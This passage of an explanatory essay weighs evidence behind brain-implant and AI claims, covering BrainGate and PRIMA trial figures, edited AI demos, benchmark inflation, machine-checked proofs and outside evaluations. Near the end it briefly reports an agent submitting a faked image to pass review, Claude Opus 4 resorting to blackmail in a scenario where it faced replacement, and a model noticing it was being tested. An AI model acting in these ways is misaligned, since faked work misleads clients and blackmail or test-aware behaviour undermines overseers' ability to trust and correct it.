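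T15 averaged 56 words per minute with the implant. Before it, he communicated at 6.3 words per minute with a head-controlled mouse and 6.8 through people who had learned to interpret his speech. This eight- to ninefold improvement is too large to be explained by how speed was measured.

The paper's highest accuracy figure, more than 99% of words correct, comes from sessions in which the participant voiced sentences shown on a screen, at about 31 words per minute. In daily life he preferred to mouth words silently because it was less tiring. When the researchers tested silent speech the same way, he reached 50 words per minute with 96.5% accuracy. Someone who read only the summary might wrongly assume that he achieved the best speed and the best accuracy under the same conditions.

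His own ratings give a better idea of ordinary conversation.

| T15's rating at home | Share of 183,060 sentences |
|---|---|
| Correct straight away | 53.3% |
| Correct after he fixed it | 12.9% |
| Mostly correct | 26.1% |
| Incorrect | 7.7% |

The summary correctly reports that 92% of sentences were at least mostly correct, but T15 accepted a sentence as "mostly correct" if about two-thirds of its words were right. His sentences averaged 10.7 words, and 53% of them were entirely correct. If every word had the same independent chance of being right, that chance would be about 94%. This estimate is crude, since longer sentences contained errors more often and errors probably clustered, but it suggests that everyday accuracy was noticeably lower than in the tests, as Card and colleagues acknowledge.

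Hours of use also need a definition. During T15's home use, the system was on for about 3,800 hours. At 56 words per minute, two million words take about 583 hours, or 15% of that time. For some of the remaining time he was controlling his computer, and for some the system was idle. Counting idle time is fair because an assistive device should be ready when its owner wants to talk, but two companies could report very different totals for the same amount of communication, depending on whether they count it.

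The study still covers only one man, T15. He relied on carers for about 20 minutes of setup a day, cables that plugged into his skull, a cart of computers too bulky to take out of the house, and an eye tracker for pressing on-screen buttons. Neuralink's implant has the advantage of needing no cables through the skin. The BrainGate team was also testing a system it had built itself, and nobody could check T15's ratings against what he had meant to say. Because the full methods are published, outsiders can see exactly where the study lacks independence.

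The researchers also recorded several demonstration films on day 874, almost 200 days after the period covered by their data, to show the system's features. Such films help explain what it is like to talk through an implant, and readers can look up in the paper how often the system works.

### PRIMA, a company trial with published results

Companies can publish trial evidence too. PRIMA is an eye implant, not a brain implant, for people who have lost their central vision to an advanced form of macular degeneration, a common disease of old age. Surgeons place a chip about two millimetres wide under the retina. Glasses with a built-in camera film the scene and project it onto the chip in infrared light. The chip turns the light into electrical pulses that stimulate the surviving cells. Max Hodak, a co-founder of Neuralink, runs Science Corporation, which owns the technology.

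Holz, Le Mer and colleagues published the company-sponsored trial in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in October 2025, as *Subretinal Photovoltaic Implant to Restore Vision in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD*. The success criterion, fixed in advance, was an improvement of at least ten letters on an eye chart after a year. Of the 38 people who received the implant, 32 took the one-year test, and 26 of them met the criterion.

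Of the 32 people tested, 26 (81%) improved. Another six were not tested because three had died, one had withdrawn and two were unavailable. Counting all six as failures, the harshest view, lowers the rate to 68% (26 of 38). The paper also reports 26 serious adverse events in 19 people, half of those with implants. Most occurred within two months of surgery, and nearly all of these resolved.

The trial had no comparison group, and everyone knew who had an implant. The glasses can also magnify the image, so part of the improvement on the eye chart may have come from magnification. A test against ordinary electronic magnifiers would show how much the chip contributes. Critics can make this argument because the company's trial was published in enough detail to support it, and the published account also reports the patients who dropped out and those who were harmed.

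### How often do implants cause harm?

BrainGate has the best long-term safety record for electrodes that penetrate the brain. Xing and colleagues summarise its first 14 participants, whom researchers followed for a total of 12,203 days between 2004 and 2021. The researchers recorded 68 device-related adverse events, six of them serious, which is about two events per person per year and one serious event per person every five or six years. One person can have several events, so these rates do not measure the share of people affected.

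More than half of the 68 adverse events were irritation or other skin changes around the incision or the connector on the head. A wireless implant should avoid most of these, but its battery and electronics can fail inside the body. None of the 14 participants had an infection inside the skull that needed hospital treatment, but with so few people, the true risk could still be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence.

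Some harm came from the care around the operation. Two participants with old brain injuries missed or never received preventive drugs and had seizures four days after surgery. Another developed a blood clot in the lung while doctors were withholding his usual anticoagulant. All three recovered or were able to continue. A larger trial at many hospitals would show whether ordinary surgical teams can prevent such problems.

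Another approach avoids piercing the brain by threading the electrodes into a vein beside it. In the SWITCH trial, four people received such a device, and scans after a year showed no blocked veins. With so few people, the true risk of a blockage within a year could still be as high as 53%.

Implants can also stop being useful without breaking. A woman in Utrecht used one at home for years, and for more than three of them it was her only way to start a conversation. Her control of it declined after about the sixth year and became too unreliable to use at seven and a half years, although nobody found a technical fault. Viewers of an accurate film from her third year could not have foreseen this. Xing and colleagues argue that researchers should record the eventual outcome of every implant, including those whose recipients stop using them or drop out of contact.

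Their review also warns against counting papers as if each described new patients. The 67 people in the count of long-term trials were the subjects of 165 papers, about two and a half per person. T15 alone accounts for several. Researchers have also published much more about how well signals can be decoded than about whether patients benefit. Of 112 studies of implants for movement, only about 18% measured clinical outcomes.

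### What a pivotal trial adds

On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that the FDA had allowed it to begin a trial called LINK, which the company described as the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the United States. *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (Dent, 2026) also reports the decision. The FDA has not approved the implant for sale. *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman) notes that the implant remains experimental and that even a successful trial would not automatically lead to approval.

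American device trials usually begin with a feasibility study, in which a few people try a design that engineers may still be changing. A later pivotal trial tests a nearly final device on enough people to support an application to sell it. Device trials generally don't have numbered phases as drug trials do, so web pages that report results from a Neuralink "Phase 3" trial are probably unreliable.

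A feasibility study can prove that something is possible. The results from Arbaugh and T15 were each enough to do that, since a paralysed man couldn't run his computer for hours a day by luck. Such a study can also reveal common problems, such as the one with Arbaugh's threads, but it is poor at finding rarer ones. If a complication affects one patient in ten, there is a 59% chance that a trial of five people will include no cases, and a 4% chance that a trial of 30 will include none. Even if none of 30 people had the complication, the true risk could still be nearly 10%, which is high for elective brain surgery.

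That calculation assumes all 30 had the same treatment. Neuralink changed its surgical technique after the first patient and has kept improving the software, so its early results combine different versions, just as a self-driving fleet's total mileage includes miles driven on different versions. In a pivotal trial, researchers can keep the design the same throughout, or at least record which version each patient had.

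The trial should also fix its measure of success and number of patients before it starts, and account for everyone who drops out. The choice of comparison will matter a great deal. *Payers, Proof, and Public Trust* (2026) recommends testing brain implants against the best existing aids, such as eye trackers, and measuring natural conversation, the burden on carers and how often patients need further surgery. Only the implant requires an operation, and T15's grid scores show that it can beat an eye tracker on one task and lose to it on another.

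Comparing patients with their own earlier performance would be simpler, but it could hide a benefit because ALS gets worse. Someone who types eight words a minute with an eye tracker today may manage only three next year, so an implant that kept them at six would have helped even though their score fell. A fairer comparison would randomly assign people to get the implant now or some months later, so that everyone who still wanted one would eventually get it. Patients would know which group they were in, but the people scoring their typing would not have to know.

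The FDA's permission is modest independent evidence in Neuralink's favour, because the agency's reviewers can demand data that the public has not seen. They had to judge that the likely benefits justified exposing more people to the risks, which is a much lower standard than showing that the implant works well enough to sell. The company's announcement did not say how many people will take part, how long the trial will run or when it might finish.

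## How do AI announcements compare with outside tests?

Unlike brain implants, which few people can try, new AI models are usually available to anyone with an internet connection soon after their release. Outsiders can therefore check many AI announcements within weeks. They have caught several misleading videos and scores, and confirmed proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades.

### Two launches from 2023 and 2024

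In December 2023 Google introduced Gemini, its new family of AI models, with a video in which Gemini seems to watch a person draw, move objects and talk, and to answer immediately. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reports that Google's staff had given the model still frames from the footage and typed their prompts, and that it was not responding to voice or video.

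Google's *How it's Made* (2023), a blog post released with the film, describes some of those prompts. In the film, Gemini recognises a game of rock, paper, scissors from a few hand gestures. According to the post, staff showed it photographs of the three gestures together and hinted that it was a game.

Google had said in the video's description that it had shortened the delays. Fortune (2023) reports that Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, told a conference that the video and all its prompts and responses were "completely real". The responses probably were real, but following a moving scene is harder than interpreting three well-chosen photographs, because the model has to identify which moments matter. The answers were curated and the live conversation was staged. Viewers believed that Gemini was processing sound and video when it wasn't. By the end of 2024, Google and OpenAI both had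 products that could talk about live video, and the demonstration reflected those products more accurately than the model Google was launching.

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition launched Devin, an AI agent (a program that carries out a task in many steps) that writes software. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Wu (2024) wrote that it could handle engineering tasks "requiring thousands of decisions". Videos showed it completing jobs that Cognition had selected, including one from Upwork, a website where people hire freelancers. The announcement also reported that Devin solved 13.86% of the problems in a benchmark of real software problems without help. This was far above the previous record, but Devin still failed on about six problems in seven.

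Outsiders later got a similar result. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025) reports that the research company Answer.AI gave Devin 20 tasks. It completed 3 and failed 14, and the other 3 were inconclusive. The first two attempts both succeeded, so a reviewer who stopped there would have judged Devin too favorably. Answer.AI's staff also found Devin hard to predict, because it could build working applications but struggled with jobs that seemed simpler. They spent a lot of time trying to fix its failed attempts.

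Three successes in 20 is 15%, close to the 13.86% Cognition reported. The match is partly luck, because the tasks were different and 3 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from 3% to 38%. Still, someone who ignored the films and read the benchmark score would have known roughly what to expect.

Devin has improved a great deal since then. Cognition wrote in a 2025 review, which its business partner WWT republished, that the share of Devin's code changes that people merged had doubled. It also reported that one customer, Litera, had increased its test coverage by 40% with Devin's help. A merge rate is a better measure than a film because it counts all the changes Devin proposed and depends on somebody accepting them. But the rate can also rise because customers learn which jobs to give Devin, and Cognition chose which customers to mention.

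### How a genuine score can mislead

Unlike a demonstration film, a benchmark tests every model on the same tasks. But a company can still choose which version of its model to enter, how much computing power to use and which scores to publish.

Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking, shows users two anonymous answers and asks which is better. The votes give each model a rating, much like a chess player's. A model that leads another by *d* points should win this share of their comparisons:

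1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 20 points therefore means winning about 53% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of the ranking, found that developers could test several private versions of a model at once without having to publish the results. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. That count is probably low because it excludes the site's separate rankings for images and code.

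If all 27 versions were equally good and each received about 1,200 votes, their ratings would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings would be about 20 points too high on average, which can move a model up several places in the ranking when the leading models are close together.

Meta had also tuned the version it entered for conversation. That version took second place, but the public release finished outside the top 30 when the site ranked it. The first score was accurate, but for a model that the public could not download. Tesla's film similarly showed a car that was not for sale. Several employees of Cohere, a Meta competitor that had also entered private versions, helped write the audit, but their involvement doesn't change the rankings.

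A company can also raise a model's score by using more computing on each question. If a model picks the right one of two answers 60% of the time and its errors are independent, having it answer each question five times and counting the most common answer raises the score to 68%. With 25 answers, the score rises to 85%. The method is legitimate, but 25 answers take 25 times as much computing as one, and a comparison is unfair if the rival answered only once.

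When Google launched Gemini in 2023, the model's headline score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was 90.0%, against 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. But Gemini's score used 32 attempts per question, and GPT-4's used one. According to Google's technical report on Gemini, GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7% when both models had one attempt per question, and Gemini led by 90.0% to 87.3% when both had 32. A buyer would need to know which comparison was closer to how they would use the model.

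Test questions can also leak into a model's training text. If a model could solve 60% of new questions but had memorised the answers to a fifth of the test, it would score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%. Even without a leak, developers can raise a model's score by training it for a benchmark's style of question. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to teaching a pupil to pass the SAT, an American university entrance exam.

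### Who owned the exam questions?

Keeping the questions secret prevents most leaks, but someone has to pay for writing them. The research organisation Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, with help from more than 60 mathematicians. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 25.2% on it, up from a previous best of 2.0%. According to a forum post cited by The Decoder, the mathematicians did not know OpenAI was involved, even after this announcement. Most had believed that only Epoch would use their problems.

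Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 questions, and that it could see the questions and solutions except for a holdout of 50. In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Epoch's side replied that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and that developers benefit from clean tests. A sceptical commenter told them to get the promise in writing and offered to bet that OpenAI would refuse. Developers do need clean tests to guide their research, but a company about to announce a record also has an interest in a high score.

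Access does not prove misuse, and the holdout was a sensible precaution, but a set of 50 questions could reveal only a large discrepancy. A model that could solve 15% of fresh questions would, by luck, get at least 12 of the 50 (24%) right about one time in 16.

Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 and measured a score of about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different selection of questions in its own test. The released model also differed from the one in the announcement. Both scores could therefore be right, but customers got the model that scored about 10%.

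Current models passed those scores long ago. But the public still can't easily judge whether a test is independent without knowing who paid for it and who could see the answers.

### Once in five tries, or five times out of five

Companies can describe the same agent as almost perfect or very unreliable depending on how they count repeated attempts. If an agent completes a task with probability *p* and makes *k* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance of succeeding every time is *p*^*k*. Researchers often call these pass@k and pass^k, respectively.

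| Chance of success per try | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 70% | 99.8% | 17% |
| 90% | More than 99.9% | 59% |
| 99% | More than 99.9% | 95% |

The figures apply only if every task is equally difficult for the agent. An agent could also average 70% by always completing seven tasks in ten and never completing the other three. Both measures would then stay at 70% however often it tried. A company that publishes both measures therefore helps buyers judge whether another attempt is likely to improve the result.

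Which measure matters depends on how easily someone can recognise a success. A programmer with a good automatic test can run an agent five times and keep the version that passes, but a patient who gets five different answers about a drug dose can't tell which is right. Repeated attempts suit mathematics unusually well because a proof can be much easier to check than to find.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers

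In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. In August the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), which it called "a selection of ten results". Readers could examine each proof but could not tell from the selection how often the model failed.

The next release was much larger. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI posted 722 papers on 372 open problems on 6 October. This time it also published how many problems it had tried, about 4,000. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

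| Result | Problems | Share of about 4,000 attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Some result posted | 372 | 9% |
| Fully solved, by OpenAI's count | About 234 | 6% |

This is an impressive result on problems that had defeated professional mathematicians, but Leech and colleagues point out that the success rate is far below the 45% OpenAI announced earlier. The two rates may cover different problems, but the October figure is a better guide to how often such a model will solve a major open problem.

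Counting failed attempts also raises the estimated cost per result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, the company used the equivalent of about 32 hours for each problem on which it posted a result, at a cost of roughly $1,000 to $11,000. At least one major result did not come from the standard procedure and probably took much more computation.

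OpenAI published the total number of problems, including the roughly 3,600 that produced nothing, although leaving those out would have made it look more impressive. But it released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only those ten, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the model received on most problems.

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of one sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on the same work. When papers are linked in this way, counting them can exaggerate the number of separate successes. OpenAI repaired another 14 proofs within days, and Leech and colleagues describe such repairs as normal in frontier mathematics.

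### What a computer-checked proof establishes

None of the three withdrawn papers came with proof code in Lean, a programming language in which people can write theorems and proofs. About 45% of the 722 papers included some Lean code. A part of Lean called the kernel checks whether every step follows from the rules of logic. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem written in Lean is true, even if an AI wrote the proof and no human understands it. A reader therefore doesn't have to trust the company or know how many attempts failed.

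People still have to check that the theorem stated in Lean matches the company's claim. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about using Lean in mathematics, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. Its sample version states that no natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is 3 or more. This looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement as well formed but reject any proof of it.

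A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required *a* to be both positive and equal to zero, no number would qualify and the theorem would be vacuously true. Lean's kernel would correctly accept a one-line proof, but that proof would not establish Fermat's Last Theorem.

How hard it is to check a statement depends on its definitions. One of OpenAI's October papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check carefully. Outsiders have also replicated the computer check.

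Checking the statement of a theorem about less familiar objects can require much more reading. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem about symmetry. The definitions that matter are in about 5,600 lines of AI-written code. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all of the most exotic groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom proved it. This is reasonable, because a wrong definition of one group would probably make the whole classification false, and so impossible to prove.

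The code may also cover less than the paper. Xena counts 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a narrower corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the full result, but a journalist who wrote that a computer had checked the whole paper would have been mistaken.

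Even running the check can require the company's help. Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean code proving Fermat's Last Theorem and asked Xena's author to look at it. His own computer ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he could not vouch for the result until he had seen the code compile. The company then gave him access to a 96-core machine, which was powerful enough.

### Could the checker be wrong?

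In August 2026, the developers of Lean's kernel published two accounts of bugs that could have let it accept a false proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that, in response, Lean now includes four additional kernels and a single command that rechecks a proof with all of them.

Several checkers are most useful when they are unlikely to make the same mistake, as with investors who each do their own checks. One of the new kernels, con-leche, comes with a proof that its method is consistent, assuming that standard set theory is. Another, con-ron, applies the same method in a different programming language. The proof covers the method in both, and the two probably aren't affected by the same bugs in the software that runs them.

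In November 2026 Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof goes further than the October result and shows that all the zeta function's important zeros lie on a single line. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that people rushed to check the proof with con-leche, which he had created only recently. Some had worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug in the checker instead of finding a real proof. Breitner writes that he has never seen an agent attempt this unless asked to.

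Outsiders can repeat the whole test of a machine-checked proof, so they don't need a trustworthy laboratory or a blinded judge. Few other products can offer evidence this good, because such a test requires a formal statement of what counts as success, and nobody can write a short one for a logo that pleases a client or a robot that cleans a kitchen.

### Agents doing paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, including architectural drawings, animations and web applications. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI published it in October 2025. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on a later round of tests, puts the median time a professional needed at 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The agent's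 score is the share of projects that pass.

| Model or agent | Published by | Date | Projects accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | CAIS and Scale AI | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | CAIS | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | CAIS | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | CAIS | July 2026 | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic | November 2026 | About 21% each |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | November 2026 | 41.3% |

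The last two rows come from Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, and both the outside tests and Anthropic's own figures show rapid progress. But no model appears in both sets of results, so the table can't show whether CAIS and Anthropic would give the same model the same score.

Outside testers also have to make many choices about how to run the test. In July, CAIS allowed $50 of computing per project for most models but up to $150 for Fable 5, which was more expensive to run. It also added a second agent that inspected the work like a demanding client and sent it back for corrections, and found that this made extra spending more useful. Some of the improvement since 2025 therefore came from better supporting software and larger budgets.

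CAIS handled missing results well. American export controls interrupted the test of Fable 5 after 218 of the 240 projects. The model scored 16.1%, which means it passed about 35 of those 218. If it had failed all 22 missing projects, its score would have been 35 / 240, or 14.6%, still well ahead of the others. If it had passed them all, its score would have been about 24%.

The choice of judge can matter even more. Human reviewers are expensive, so CAIS tried AI judges. They would have given GPT-5.5 roughly 19%, almost three times the human reviewers' score, and Opus 4.8 roughly 21%, about two and a half times the human reviewers' score. The AI judges put the models in about the right order, so their rankings may be useful even when their scores are badly inflated. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked picture of a 3D model. A judge had to open the 3D model itself to notice, much as a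 visitor to Theranos would have had to look behind the machine on display.

### Work that an employer would accept

Epoch AI tested agents on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. In October 2026, Hong and colleagues reported that the top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the scoring rubric. In an earlier attempt that February, AI had failed every task one Epoch researcher gave it.

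A rubric score measures the share of requirements met, not the share of tasks completed. An agent that meets 13 of 20 requirements on every task scores 65% without finishing any of them, and the missing requirements could be trivial or could make the work unusable. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models the following month, including the two leaders on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

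That is compatible with Fable 5.2's 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, because a freelance client judges one finished product, whereas an employer expects consistently good work across many kinds of task. Epoch is also an unusual workplace, and its staff both wrote the tasks and decided what was good enough. They would know best what a useful result looks like, but other employers might accept less.

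Another outside test produced a different ranking. Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, gives agents multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting. *APEX Benchmarks* puts Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 75.5%, plus or minus 4.7 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 second with 73.5%, plus or minus 4.9. If the two errors are independent, the margin of error on the difference is √(4.7² + 4.9²), or 6.8 points. The 2-point lead is smaller than that, so it is no reason to prefer one model over the other. Fable 5.1, a joint leader in Epoch's October test, came third with 68.6%. Because rankings differ between tests, buyers may learn more from one that resembles their own work.

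These testers also have commercial ties. Mercor sells services to the industry it ranks, and Epoch accepted OpenAI funding for FrontierMath. Their results are still more independent than a developer's because the testers chose the tasks and published scores too unflattering for a developer to advertise.

### Testing before release

Anyone can test a model after its release, but outsiders need the developer's permission to test it earlier. Those with early access include two government bodies (Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and research groups such as METR and Apollo Research. They look mainly for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and for deceptive behaviour. They usually work under voluntary agreements, so the developer has a say in how long they can test and what they can see.

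Outside testers who get more access to a model may have less freedom to publish what they find. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning and answered questions about how it had trained the model, giving METR information that an ordinary customer could not have obtained. METR chose and ran its own tests, but because some of this information was confidential, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report.

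Test results can also be less reliable when a model recognises that it is being tested. In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that someone was probably testing it.

Developers sometimes publish results that make their own products look bad. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs of an invented scenario where a company planned to replace it. This result is more believable than a flattering one from the same source. But Anthropic chose which experiments to run, and it had something to gain from publishing because it presents itself as a safety-minded company.

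New laws require some disclosure. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and document attempts to make them misbehave. A voluntary code that accompanies the law also commits its signatories to using independent outside evaluators in many cases. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks when they release a new frontier model, and to state how far outside evaluators were involved. It does not require them to use outside evaluators.
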